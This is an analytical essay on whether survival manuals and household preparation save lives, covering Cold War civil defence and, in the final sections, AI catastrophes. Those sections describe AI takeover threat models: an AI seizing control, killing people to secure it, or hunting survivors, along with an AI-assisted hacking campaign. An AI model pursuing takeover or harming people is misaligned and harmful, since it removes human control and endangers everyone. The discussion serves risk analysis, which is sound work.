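The closest test in Amberson and colleagues' review took place in Israel, where Moran Bodas and colleagues recruited Jewish adults online. One group read about a possible future war and watched a video about the 2006 war in Lebanon. Another was offered cash for completing preparations, a third worked through ideas meant to strengthen its motivation, and a fourth saw an official animation and could download a civil defence brochure. Two weeks later, the researchers asked participants about their preparations. Amberson and colleagues combined the four approaches when they calculated their average, so it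 can't show which worked best. They also judged the trial to have a high risk of bias, partly because many participants dropped out.

In 2016 Hamilton Bean and colleagues reported on interviews and focus groups about mock phone alerts for a radiological emergency. Messages of 90 characters, then the limit for American phone alerts, tended to leave people confused about what the danger was and what to do. The participants were not in danger, but their responses fit what happened in Hawaii, where many people looked for more information before they sheltered. Reading a guide beforehand could make a short alert easier to understand, but the researchers did not test this.

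### Whether supply kits help

Even a perfect trial of persuasion would show only whether people prepared, not whether preparing helped them. *The Promotion of ‘Grab Bags’ as a Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy* (Pickering, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) reports that Tara Heagele reviewed the research on supply kits and found a lack of evidence for their effectiveness. She nevertheless recommended that officials keep promoting them, because they might support people until help arrives. A 2023 paper by Heagele and colleagues still described the effect of preparedness on illness and death in disasters as unknown.

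Pickering and colleagues' review shows how the gap arose. Of the 31 articles they examined, 22 measured how prepared people were by whether they owned a kit. This assumes that kits work, so these studies can only show who owns one. Evidence from actual use was mostly anecdotal, such as an account of a Nepalese woman whose bag was useful after an earthquake.

The contents also have little research behind them. Another team compared 71 American lists and found that some were long enough to overwhelm people and others too short to be adequate. They called for a standard list with evidence on which items help most. A family with $20 to spend has no good data on whether to buy water containers or a radio first.

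These findings do not show that kits are useless. A large trial could show this if people with kits fared no better than people without them and the confidence interval was narrow enough to exclude any worthwhile benefit. The interval for supplies in Amberson and colleagues' review is very wide, from 0.13 to 284.37, and it concerns whether people obtained supplies, not whether the supplies helped.

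A trial that measured deaths would have to be enormous. Suppose a disaster kills two people in every 10,000 and a kit would halve the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 235,000 people with kits and as many without, and the disaster would have to strike all of them. It would be easier to count people who ran out of drinking water, missed essential medicine or needed rescuers to bring supplies. Amberson and colleagues found only one study that measured use of health care. It had 34 participants and found no effect.

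Until someone collects such data, the case for kits depends on what each item does. People without water are in danger within days, so a few stored litres will help if the taps run dry and no tanker comes. This justifies filling some bottles, which costs almost nothing, but it is a weaker reason to spend $118 on a full kit, especially for a family that would have to go without something else to buy it.

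## How governments and opponents used the manuals politically

British ministers in the early 1980s defended household advice on the grounds that it supported the nuclear deterrent, and their opponents attacked it for the same reason. Americans had quarrelled twenty years earlier about who could afford a shelter. The Swiss had also quarrelled, over a civil defence book that questioned the loyalty of the left. Historians can reconstruct much of this from speeches, letters and official files, but these sources provide far more evidence of why governments gave the advice than of whether it would have worked.

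### The American shelter boom and bust

President John F. Kennedy took up civil defence partly under pressure. Air & Space Magazine's *Inside JFK's Secret Doomsday Bunker* reports that in May 1961 Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York and a likely rival at the next election, urged him to start a national shelter programme. On 25 July, during a crisis over Berlin, Kennedy told Americans on television that they should know where to go if bombs began to fall. The $207 million programme that followed was mainly for finding and stocking public shelters. He had suggested private shelters only obliquely, as American Heritage puts it, but worried citizens soon jammed the phone lines of local civil defence offices.

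In September, *Life* magazine printed shelter plans with a letter from Kennedy, and its cover promised that 97 out of 100 people could be saved. In a discussion published by DASA, the Pentagon's nuclear weapons agency, one participant called that issue of the magazine "an inspired piece", meaning that officials had prompted it. The promise was too optimistic even by the government's figures. The Saturday Evening Post's *Rethinking Kennedy’s Camelot* cites an official estimate that an attack would kill 21 million Americans directly and that fallout would kill another 13 million if there were no shelters. If shelters had saved all 13 million, about 12 in every 100 Americans would still have died.

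Many people looked at shelters, but few bought one. *The Struggle to Sell Survival* (2019), a history of the trade, describes a Michigan lumber dealer who had more than 2,000 visitors to his model shelter in eight weeks but sold only one shelter. Another dealer's workmen took ten hours to assemble a kit that the manufacturer said two men could put up in two to four hours. His door-to-door salesmen sold none, despite a $100 commission. Americans bought an estimated 200,000 kits in 1961 and 1962, or one for every 900 people. The number of shelters is uncertain because some owners kept theirs secret and others hired a contractor instead of buying a kit. By the start of 1963, some 600 shelter companies had filed for bankruptcy.

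People gave many reasons for not buying shelters. Some couldn't afford one, and others wanted to see how things turned out in Berlin. One man shouted at a salesman that more shelters made someone more likely to start a war. The columnist James Reston complained that the policy favoured the rich over the poor and homeowners over renters, and a Jesuit priest, L. C. McHugh, caused an uproar by arguing that a family could rightly use force to keep its neighbours out. *The Struggle to Sell Survival* interprets the bust as a public rejection of survival as a consumer choice. That is probably part of the explanation, but people waiting for news from Berlin were only postponing a purchase, and the evidence comes largely from disappointed salesmen and people angry enough to write to the government.

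In November 1961 Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger warned him that the question of private shelters had "turned ugly". The administration shifted to public shelters, offering schools, hospitals and similar institutions up to $25 per space, but Congress granted only a fraction of the money. Two-thirds of American fallout shelters were in areas close to likely targets, according to *Nuclear Fallout Shelters Were Never Going to Work*.

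The episode is unusually good evidence about how many people act on survival advice (*a* in the lives-saved product). Americans had a presidential appeal, detailed plans in a mass-market magazine, government-backed loans and a real crisis, yet well under 1% of households bought a kit.

### *Protect and Survive* and its opponents

The Home Office planned to hold back *Protect and Survive* until war seemed likely. In December 1979 NATO decided to base American cruise missiles in Britain and other European countries, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Within weeks *The Times* ran articles on how poorly prepared Britain was, and the BBC programme *Panorama* then showed some of the unreleased *Protect and Survive* films. The government put the booklet on sale in May 1980, largely because people were asking to see it.

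Many opponents found the British government's guide *Protect and Survive* absurd. History Today's *How Not to Prepare for Nuclear War* (2020) compares the guide's shelter of doors, suitcases and cushions to a den that children build from a sofa. Raymond Briggs's *When the Wind Blows* (1982) is a picture book about an elderly couple who faithfully follow the official advice and die of radiation sickness.

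The historian E. P. Thompson wrote the best-known reply, the pamphlet *Protest and Survive*, in answer to a letter in *The Times* from another historian, Michael Howard. Howard feared that a limited Soviet strike on weapons based in Britain would cause so much political turmoil that nobody would believe Britain could still use its own weapons. He therefore called protecting a large part of the population "an indispensable element of deterrence". Thompson answered that such preparations helped people think of nuclear war as something a country could fight and survive, and that protest was the only realistic civil defence.

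Opponents soon moved from mockery to refusing to take part in civil defence. Manchester declared itself a nuclear-free city in November 1980, and many other Labour councils followed. In June 1981 the Labour Party sent councils an advice note that called the government's plans a "fraudulent waste of scarce resources" and said the money would be better spent on education, housing and peacetime emergencies. In 1982 the government cancelled a national exercise, Hard Rock, because so many councils refused to join. The next year it made regulations that legally required councils to prepare civil defence plans. *If All Else Fails ... Survival* (Buscemi, 2020) describes an unprecedented alliance of scientists, doctors, artists, CND, Labour and local authorities that used the booklet's weak credibility to attack Margaret Thatcher's government.

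Work on the booklet began before Thatcher took office. *British Civil Defence Policy in Response to the Threat of Nuclear Attack* (Arnold, 2014) says it began under a Labour government. *The Civil Defence Hiatus* (Farrell, 2009) dates the planning of the campaign to 1973–75, which would mean it started under the Conservative government that preceded Labour. Either way, officials were working on it years before the dispute over cruise missiles, so they can't have designed it to win that dispute.

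### The plan to empty American cities

American planners of the 1970s and early 1980s wanted to move people out of likely target areas during a crisis, a policy they called crisis relocation. *Three Minutes to Midnight* (Donelson 2014) explains that residents of high-risk areas were to stay temporarily in "host communities", and that officials told the public to prepare for natural disasters at the same time. The congressional study on Atomic Archive notes that evacuation costs little in peacetime, because a government spends most of the money only if it carries out the plan. The planners assumed that several days of intense crisis would precede an attack and that leaders would be willing to use those days to evacuate people.

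In 1982 President Ronald Reagan proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion civil defence programme centred on relocation. The idea had already drawn bad publicity after T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told the reporter Robert Scheer that Americans could dig a hole, cover it with doors and three feet of earth, and all survive if there were enough shovels. The Oak Ridge trials support his claim about the shelter, but not his claim that everyone would survive.

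The government's casualty estimates assumed that an evacuation would succeed, and critics mostly disputed this. They argued that traffic would trap people on the roads, that small towns couldn't feed the newcomers, and that an enemy could aim at the evacuees or attack before they had left. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejected the plan and published its own booklet, which told residents that their only protection was preventing nuclear war. According to Dissent's *The Lie of “Crisis Relocation”*, "virtually the entire scientific and medical community" had dismissed the policy. This is an exaggeration. Several medical and scientific groups campaigned against the plan, but civil defence had prominent supporters, including the physicists Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner.

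FEMA responded by saying less. A FEMA official told the reporter Ed Zuckerman that public reaction had forced the agency to plan for nuclear war "in a low-key way" (*The Last Picture Show*, Alicia Patterson Foundation). The official expected people to listen once a crisis came. Congress gave Reagan much less for civil defense than he had asked for, and FEMA dropped crisis relocation in the mid-1980s.

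### Swiss shelters and the red book

Switzerland required shelters by law instead of trying to persuade people to build them. From 1963 new buildings in all but the smallest municipalities had to include a nuclear shelter, and in 1971 the government extended the rule to the whole country. The public sector paid at least 70% of the cost, according to *Calculating the Apocalypse* (Berger Ziauddin, 2018). By 1982 the shelters had 4.75 million places for 6.3 million people, and by 2006 they had more places than the country had inhabitants.

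Swiss engineers justified the programme with what they called an efficiency ratio:

efficiency ratio = fall in the chance of dying ÷ chance of dying without the measure

If 60% of people would die without shelters and 6% with them, shelters would prevent 54 of every 60 deaths, a ratio of 90%. The numerator is *r* in the lives-saved product. In the mid-1960s the engineers concluded that shelters able to withstand 15 psi, costing 1,000 francs per person, would achieve 90% whatever weapons the enemy used. They relied on foreign data and mathematical models because they lacked the time and staff for extensive tests of their own. Their confidence in the figures helped the guidelines win approval without objection, although shelters protect only people who reach them in time.

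The government also wanted to prepare people mentally. In November 1969 it sent every household a small red book called *Zivilverteidigung* ("Civil Defence"). The government printed 2.6 million copies at a cost of 4.7 million francs, according to Insubrica Historica's *Cold war in Switzerland*. Five of the book's 320 pages describe the consequences of an atomic attack. Others cover burst dams, revolutionary organisations, and the dangers of pacifism and defeatism. Swissinfo's *Civil protection celebrates half century* names Colonel Albert Bachmann as the author and mentions advice on resisting a foreign occupation. Fear of occupation was understandable, since Warsaw Pact troops had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. But the book also implied that left-wing Swiss citizens might help an occupier.

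Protesters burned copies of Switzerland's 1969 civil defence book, and many bookshops let people exchange theirs for critical reading, according to the German weekly Jungle World. The Swiss writer Vogt titled a 1969 essay on the book *Ein Parteibuch der Angst?* ("A party membership book of fear?"). The book caused embarrassment for years, according to the Swiss National Museum's *The civil defence of 1969* (2022).

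The shelters were much more popular than the book. *Switzerland prepares to survive a nuclear war* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1982) reported a survey in which only 1% of Swiss people thought civil defence unnecessary and more than 70% believed that such preparation would make a nuclear war survivable. Resistance still grew during the 1980s. *Framing Civil Defence Critique* (Marti, 2022) describes 38 men in Zurich who set their civil defence service books in concrete and threw them into a river. Thomas Schnyder, a child psychiatrist, offered to serve in natural and civil disasters but refused any duty connected with nuclear war. The authorities rejected the distinction, and a court fined him in 1986.

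### Duty, deterrence, morale or fantasy

Governments usually described civil defence as a duty to their citizens. The Conservative manifesto of 1983 called it a humanitarian duty, and the Home Office minister Patrick Mayhew told Parliament that even people who wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons could support it. This explanation is fairly convincing for Switzerland, given its spending. In 1984 it spent 500 million francs on shelters, nearly 80 francs (about £25) per inhabitant. Britain was spending about £26 million a year on all civil defence in 1980, less than 50 pence per person.

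The British government could have been sincere despite its low budget. Arnold cites the historian James Stafford's view that, with so little money, better preparations would have brought most citizens only marginal benefits. According to a summary by the Institute of Historical Research, Matthew Grant's study of the years up to 1968 found that costs and anti-nuclear campaigns effectively forced the government to admit that no preparations it could afford would make a real difference. But if officials believed that, the later booklet is harder to accept as a serious effort to save lives.

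The evidence is stronger that British governments wanted civil defence to support deterrence. In 1956 a ministerial committee wrote privately that home defence should help to prevent war, "but not to insure against the failure of the deterrent". In 1981 the government told the public the opposite, in a leaflet that called civil defence spending an "insurance premium" in case deterrence failed. The committee's paper is better evidence of what ministers thought at the time because they weren't writing for voters, though it is 25 years older than the leaflet. Shirley Summerskill, a Labour minister, took a similar line to the committee in 1977, when she told Parliament that civil defence planning must also be directed towards deterrence.

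In *War Plan UK* (1982), the journalist Duncan Campbell argued that the policy was "cosmetic" and that its real purpose was to control the public, since people who stayed at home would leave the roads clear for the military. The education researcher John Preston, whom Arnold interviewed, concluded that politicians distributed the information more to win consensus than to ensure survival. The sociologist Guy Oakes described early American civil defence as "emotion management", an effort to turn terror of the bomb into a fear that people could control. In *Building a Bunker Society*, Masco argues that presenting bunker life as livable, even exciting, helped to militarise American society.

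Farrell, in an undergraduate dissertation based on newly released files, points out a weakness in Campbell's argument. Campbell had little access to government papers, so he had to infer motives from published advice. But the same advice could have had different motives. Officials might have told people to stay at home because they wanted empty roads, or because they had calculated the radiation dose people would receive in a traffic jam.

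In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for nuclear war, reactor meltdowns and huge oil spills. He called them "fantasy documents", meaning plans that have no chance of working but serve as symbols of control, order and stability. His argument does not depend on deceit, since the planners may believe in their plans. Organisations have to plan for disasters they have never experienced, and they can make a plan look reasonable by comparing it to something familiar, such as a hurricane evacuation.

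Crisis relocation fits Clarke's term best. It required days of warning, orderly traffic and generous host towns, and nobody had tested these together on anything like the necessary scale. *Protect and Survive* fits only in part. A household with a few days could have built the inner refuge, but the guide gave little support for its brief promise of normal life after the all-clear. The Swiss shelters don't fit, because they were actually built and equipped with doors and ventilation. The underground medical service planned alongside them comes closer, since in 1983 it was still short of 75,000 female volunteers. The term is useful for asking whether a plan could work, but applying it requires checking each part of the plan first.

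### Whether survival advice makes war more likely

Critics' most serious charge was that the guides made war more likely. The Labour MP Robin Cook accused the government of trying to create a "war psychosis" that would make people more willing to contemplate war. Other critics thought that leaders who expected their people to survive would take greater risks, that an enemy might mistake preparations for the start of an attack, or that shelters would draw money and attention away from disarmament.

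Defenders replied that buying insurance doesn't cause accidents. Campbell objected that an insurer pays for rebuilding after a loss, which the government had no plan to do. This is a fair criticism of the word "insurance", but it doesn't show that sheltering is dangerous. Another Labour MP, Eric Deakins, argued in 1983 that civil defence was unnecessary if deterrence worked, but that follows only if deterrence can never fail.

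Supporters and critics of civil defence agreed about more than they admitted. The Conservative MP Douglas Hogg said in 1980 that an enemy had to believe Britain would use its weapons, and that this required effective civil defence. His argument implied that a government with a protected population would be more willing to fight a nuclear war, which was what the critics feared. They disagreed with Hogg about whether this willingness would make an enemy more cautious or make both sides more reckless.

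There is little sign that the advice made the British or American public complacent. National membership of CND grew from about 4,000 in 1979 to about 100,000 by 1984. Arnold reports that the share of voters who considered defence a major issue rose from 2% in 1979 to 38% in 1983. Cruise missiles and the Falklands War must explain much of this, but the booklet plainly didn't calm people. Kennedy's speech also frightened many Americans. Switzerland best supports the critics, because most people there did come to believe that nuclear war was survivable. But the country was neutral and had no nuclear weapons, so this confidence could hardly make its leaders more willing to start a nuclear war.

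There is much less evidence about leaders. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy asked his civil defence chief, Steuart Pittman, how to protect people in cities within range of the missiles, and learned that he could do little quickly. His question suggests that civilian protection may affect decisions in a crisis, but it doesn't show that he would have attacked Cuba if the cities had had better shelters.

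The danger of alarming an enemy depends heavily on timing. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its officers in Western capitals to look for signs of a coming nuclear attack, including civil defence preparations. Some supporters of civil defence wanted an evacuation to send such a signal. A group of Conservative MPs wrote in 1980 that an orderly evacuation during tense negotiations would be evidence of "serious intent". If each side treats the other's evacuation as a warning and begins its own, as Kearny proposed the United States should do, both may come to think war is certain. A booklet sold in peacetime carries much less of this risk than the Home Office's original plan to broadcast the advice only when war seemed near.

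The claim that civil defence took money from prevention is weak for Britain, where a year's civil defence budget would have paid for little more than one day of military spending. The claim that it took attention from prevention is stronger, because campaigners, councils and ministers spent years arguing about the booklet. But much of that argument was about disarmament, and the booklet gave campaigners something easy to criticise.

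A small calculation shows how large the effect on war would have to be. Suppose a guide reduces deaths in a war by a share s but raises the chance of war by a share k. It costs lives on average if

k > s ÷ (1 − s)

A guide that would prevent 10% of the deaths in a war does harm overall if it raises the chance of war by more than about 11%, for instance from 1% a year to 1.12%. Historians could not detect such a small change. A guide that would prevent only 1% of the deaths does harm if it raises the chance of war by just over 1%, but it also gives leaders almost no reason to take greater risks. The charge that preparing the public encourages leaders to risk war is therefore more plausible for mass evacuation or a national shelter system than for a leaflet, although nobody has measured how much any of them changes the chance of war.

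### Bad motives and good advice

Official files can show what ministers told one another, and letters and protests can show how some people responded, but both records are incomplete. The British government still keeps many relevant papers closed. Arnold was able to interview a CND leader and academics, but none of the ministers or civil servants who had made the decisions. Arnold's study also doesn't assess how effective civil defence was technically.

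A government's motives for publishing a manual don't determine whether its advice would work. The Home Office may have wanted to keep people off the roads, but staying inside would still have protected many of them from fallout. The Swiss engineers seem to have been sincere, but their figure of 90% could be badly wrong. *When the Wind Blows* is good evidence of what British readers feared, but it can't be used to estimate the radiation dose behind a lean-to of doors and earth.

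Distrust of the government could still lower *a*, but ridicule in peacetime does not reliably predict what people would do after a warning siren. The people who laughed at *Protect and Survive* in 1980 had no reason to take their doors off the hinges then, and nobody knows how many would have done so if war had seemed days away.

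## Whether preparation could help in an AI catastrophe or prevent extinction

Neither human extinction nor an AI catastrophe on the scale these guides describe has ever happened, so the evidence consists of arguments, models and invented scenarios. Parts of some scenarios have precedents, such as blackouts, pandemics and mass layoffs. Household supplies could save lives in several of these scenarios, but they could do very little to prevent extinction, and probably nothing against an AI that had gained lasting control and was trying to kill everyone.

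### Three steps to extinction

In 2020 Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divided the path to extinction into three steps. A catastrophe has to begin, then grow to a global scale, and then either kill everyone or prevent humanity from ever recovering. The chance that a particular danger causes extinction is therefore

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe in a given period, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Prevention lowers c, response lowers g and resilience lowers e.

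The following figures for an engineered pandemic are invented, as are the effects of each measure:

| Measure | c | g | e | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Many households can stay at home for two weeks | 10% | 19% | 5% | 0.095% |
| A few hundred people live in isolated refuges | 10% | 20% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Laboratories and DNA suppliers become harder to misuse | 5% | 20% | 5% | 0.05% |

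Household supplies mainly affect g, because people who can stay at home spread less disease. They hardly change e, since two weeks of food would run out long before anyone could rebuild farming or industry. They might save a million lives in this pandemic while barely changing the chance of extinction.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which of the three probabilities a given amount of money could halve the most times, because halving any of them halves p. A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. For a hostile AI, c might be 10%, g 50% and e 80%, which gives a 4% chance of extinction. A refuge that lowered e to 79% would reduce the chance of extinction only to 3.95%, whereas halving c would reduce it to 2%. Lowering e by one percentage point does reduce the risk more when c and g are high, but this helps only if a refuge can lower e by that much.

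A hostile AI has been classed as an "agency risk", in which somebody or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. Unlike an asteroid, an intelligent enemy can look for survivors, work out where people would hide and prepare for that. A published survival guide would help it do this.

The strongest link between household supplies and preventing extinction is probably indirect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that one catastrophe can weaken the defences against the next, so two in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone. Supplies that helped a country keep functioning after a blackout could make it slightly better at handling a later pandemic. Nobody has estimated how large this effect is. The formula also leaves out existential catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent loss of control to AI.

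### Refuges, islands and emergency food

A refuge helps humanity recover only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can do something for the recovery that people outside can't. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, checked a long list of proposed disasters against these conditions and found that most failed at least one. For example, earthquakes and hurricanes would leave plenty of survivors elsewhere, and a runaway AI could probably destroy a refuge easily.

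Some people already live in places that would serve as refuges. An American nuclear submarine carries more than 100 people and can stay underwater for over 90 days, though many crews have been all male. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern supply chains. Beckstead found only two kinds of disaster in which people in a purpose-built refuge might plausibly be the only survivors: a pandemic engineered to kill everybody, and cobalt bombs, hypothetical weapons that would spread long-lasting radioactivity. He doubted that either would kill everyone outside the refuge.

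Beckstead was more hopeful about refuges in a global famine or a social collapse. Refuges would add almost nothing to the world's food supply, but a secret, isolated one might keep its food when people elsewhere fought over theirs or shared it until nobody had enough. It would also have people, tools and skills in one place while other survivors were scattered. The economist Robin Hanson suggested including hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because a hundred people can't run an industrial society. Beckstead replied that many people with those skills would survive outside anyway.

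The philosopher Karim Jebari argues that refuges might protect against disasters nobody has thought of. Beckstead expected unknown disasters to resemble the known ones, which are mostly too large or too small for a refuge to matter. This is a reasonable guess, but known disasters are weak evidence about unknown ones. If refuges are worth building, there may be cheap ways to do it. *Islands as refuges for surviving* describes retrofitted nuclear submarines as among the most cost-effective options.

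Whole islands can hold far more people. Boyd and Wilson, in *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, looked for island nations that could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person per day after a severe nuclear winter. Of the 38 they checked, Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu met that threshold. New Zealand would have enough food even if its crops fell by 61%, according to The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023).

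Even if New Zealand can grow enough food, it may not be able to harvest and deliver it. The country has closed its only oil refinery and moves food almost entirely by road, and only 1.2% of its vehicles had electric motors in 2022. Boyd and Wilson think that without imported diesel, spare parts and chemicals, it could return to 18th-century farming. This is a serious weakness in the popular plan of buying a house in New Zealand, because the buyer would depend on the same food deliveries as everyone else.

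No country is safe from every catastrophe. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, volcanoes, asteroids, cyberattacks, electrical disasters and pandemics. Australia ranked highest, partly because it is remote and grows a lot of food, but its alliance with the United States could make it a target. Isolation also conflicts with trade, and a large industrial base helps prevent collapse but makes a country more dependent on technology. The ranking is based partly on how often writers had mentioned each country, so it shows what kinds of place may do well but doesn't measure their chances.

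Emergency food production could protect far more people than refuges. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), by David Denkenberger and colleagues, deals with foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms. *Methane Single Cell Protein* looks at protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, and estimates that factories could meet the world's protein needs in 2.5 to 4.5 years, at a retail price of $3 to $5 a kilogram. A household's two weeks of food would cover only about 1.5% of a 2.5-year wait, so most people would depend on large stocks, surviving harvests and rationing.

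These factories also need electricity and industry, so they might work after a volcanic eruption but not after a cyberattack that destroyed power grids worldwide. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) modelled that case for maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. In the model, yields fell by 15 to 37% in the first year, when farmers could still ration their stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, and by 35 to 48% once those ran out. Parts of Europe and the Americas lost up to 75%. The real losses could be larger, because the model left out improved crop varieties for lack of data.

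### Six kinds of AI disaster

The value of preparing for an AI catastrophe depends on what the AI does. The table gives rough judgements for a household in a rich country, using the three factors that are multiplied to estimate lives saved: the number of people at stake (N), the extra share who act because of a guide (a) and the fall in their risk of death (r). Nobody has measured these values, so the judgements are based on similar events and on argument.

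| Scenario | Warning | Likely survivors | Household action that matters | N | a | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on power or payments | Usually none | Nearly everyone if it lasts days, far fewer if it lasts a year | Water, medicine, cash, backup for medical devices | Small for days, huge for a year | Small to moderate | Tiny for most people, large for a few |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Days to weeks for most people | Most people, unless someone designs it to kill everyone | Staying at home, well-fitting respirators | Huge | Small | Possibly large |
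| War that AI speeds up or causes | Minutes to days | Most of the world at first, fewer if famine follows | Shelter from fallout | Large | Small | Large against fallout, small against blast or famine |
| Sudden job loss | Weeks to months | Nearly everyone | Savings, continued medical care | Small | Small | Small |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Years | Possibly everyone, without control over their future | None that works for one household | Unknown | Not applicable | Near zero |
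| AI takeover | Possibly none | Anything from nobody to nearly everyone | None against a lasting takeover, ordinary supplies if it fails | Up to everyone | Small | Near zero if the AI wants everyone dead |

### Attacks on power and payments

Cyberattacks have so far disrupted electricity only briefly. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours, and engineers restored it partly by operating equipment by hand. Jehn and colleagues think older grids may withstand such attacks better, since some modern ones can no longer run without their digital controls.

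Evidence from 2025 suggests that more attackers may be able to attempt to cause a long national blackout. Anthropic reported in November that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. The group's aim was spying, and it got into only a few of them. In December attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms, but the electricity kept flowing. Neither case shows how likely a long national blackout is. AI systems have become much better at hacking since then, so the limited success of these attacks is only weak evidence that future ones would fail.

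Suppose an attack leaves 10 million people without power and running water for a week. A guide persuaded an extra 5% of them to store water, and this lowers their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. The guide would save 10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 50 lives. The figure is small because most people would find water somehow. For someone who depends on a powered breathing machine, a charged backup battery could lower the risk of death by much more.

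If the blackout lasted six months, many more lives would be at stake, but two weeks of food would cover less than a tenth of that time. A failure of payments alone would be less dangerous, and a few weeks of cash might be enough to get through it. The passwords and family code words that AI guides recommend protect people's money far more than their lives.

### A pandemic made with AI's help

Households could probably do more to protect themselves in a pandemic than in any other AI disaster. If someone notices the disease early and it doesn't start nearby, people would have days or weeks of warning and could reduce their risk by staying away from others. But a disease that spreads for weeks before causing symptoms could reach most cities before anybody knew about it.

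The best available estimate of the risk comes from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 successful forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, which a model had already done before the study came out. At 1.5% a year, the chance over a decade is about 14%. The experts thought that better safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders would lower the annual risk to 0.4%.

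These are opinions about an event with no close precedent, and the same experts had expected AI to take years longer to pass the test. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would also be far smaller than COVID-19. The study is a reason to take AI-assisted outbreaks seriously, but we can't tell from it how likely a civilisation-threatening one is.

Norman recommends a reusable respirator, a rubber mask with replaceable filters, which costs about £20 to £40. The filters stop nearly all particles, but air can leak in around the edges of the mask. American workplace regulators assume that a half-face respirator cuts exposure about tenfold, but only if the wearer has been trained and fit-tested. Beards break the seal, family members may need different sizes, and nobody can eat or sleep in the mask. It is therefore most useful for short, unavoidable trips, and stored food and medicine make fewer of those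 necessary.

Suppose 50 million people in a country face infection, and a guide leads an extra 1% of them to prepare in this way, lowering their chance of dying by two percentage points. The guide would save 50,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 10,000 lives. The true benefit would be larger, because people who avoid infection don't infect others. People who have to go to work would benefit less from stored food and more from the respirator.

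A government can also close its borders. During COVID-19, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, according to figures cited by Jehn and colleagues. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* found plausible conditions in which closing an island's borders would be worth the cost. The disease would have to be more severe to justify a long closure, or one that also stopped trade.

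### War, unemployment and gradual loss of influence

A nuclear war would kill in the same ways whether people or AI started it, so the advice to shelter from fallout would still apply. But if governments relied on AI to detect attacks and choose responses, they might have only minutes to notice a false alarm, and households would lose the days of warning from rising tension that many Cold War plans assumed. AI could also forge official instructions, a particular problem for guides that tell people to wait for the radio. A few rules learned beforehand, such as going to a basement, would then be more useful.

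Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND examined whether an AI could use nuclear weapons to kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that it probably couldn't, even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, because people are too widely scattered and the smoke's effects would be less severe than those of the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. A conflict limited to one region would leave an even larger part of the world able to send food and doctors.

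Losing a job can, in rare cases, lead to death. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found in 2009 that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50 to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Those layoffs happened in the 1980s, when other employers were still hiring. If AI replaced workers in most occupations at once, savings might help a family keep its home and medical treatment for some months. After that, survival would depend on what the government paid people who could no longer earn a living.

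Household preparation would help even less if people lost influence gradually. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in all these roles, those institutions would have less reason to care what people wanted. Krueger (2026), a co-author, thinks this could end in human extinction even without a sudden AI revolt.

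There may be no clear moment when the catastrophe begins, so nobody would know when to open the emergency supplies, and the three-step model fits badly. Any defence would have to be collective, such as laws that keep people in charge of important decisions or give everyone a share of the wealth that AI produces. The argument is plausible but has almost no direct evidence. The indirect evidence from states that live on oil revenue and need little from their citizens is mixed. Some have neglected their citizens, but Norway has not.

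### Whether anyone could survive an AI takeover

People disagree widely about how many would die in a takeover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from an AI safety organisation, estimates that about half of humanity would die on average and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%. The extinction figure comes roughly from adding three causes:

- 15% for industrial growth that destroys the environment people need
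- 5% for killings during the takeover or to secure it
- 4% for AI that actively wants to kill people

In the remaining 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, which adds roughly another quarter of humanity to the expected deaths.

The relatively low figure for industrial growth rests on the argument that keeping people alive might delay an AI's expansion into space by less than a year and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by less than a billionth. Even a very slight wish to keep humans alive could therefore be enough for the AI to do so. One reader accepted this reasoning but still thought there was at most a 10 to 15% chance that an AI would care even that much. Redwood Research describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative, so the figures are mainly useful for showing where the disagreement lies.

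Preparation would not necessarily help even if there is a 75% chance that somebody survives, because in most cases where people survive, the AI chooses to spare them. In one possible scenario, an AI ruins the Earth's surface but keeps humans alive in a shelter. The AI would provide that shelter, so a family couldn't improve its chances by digging its own.

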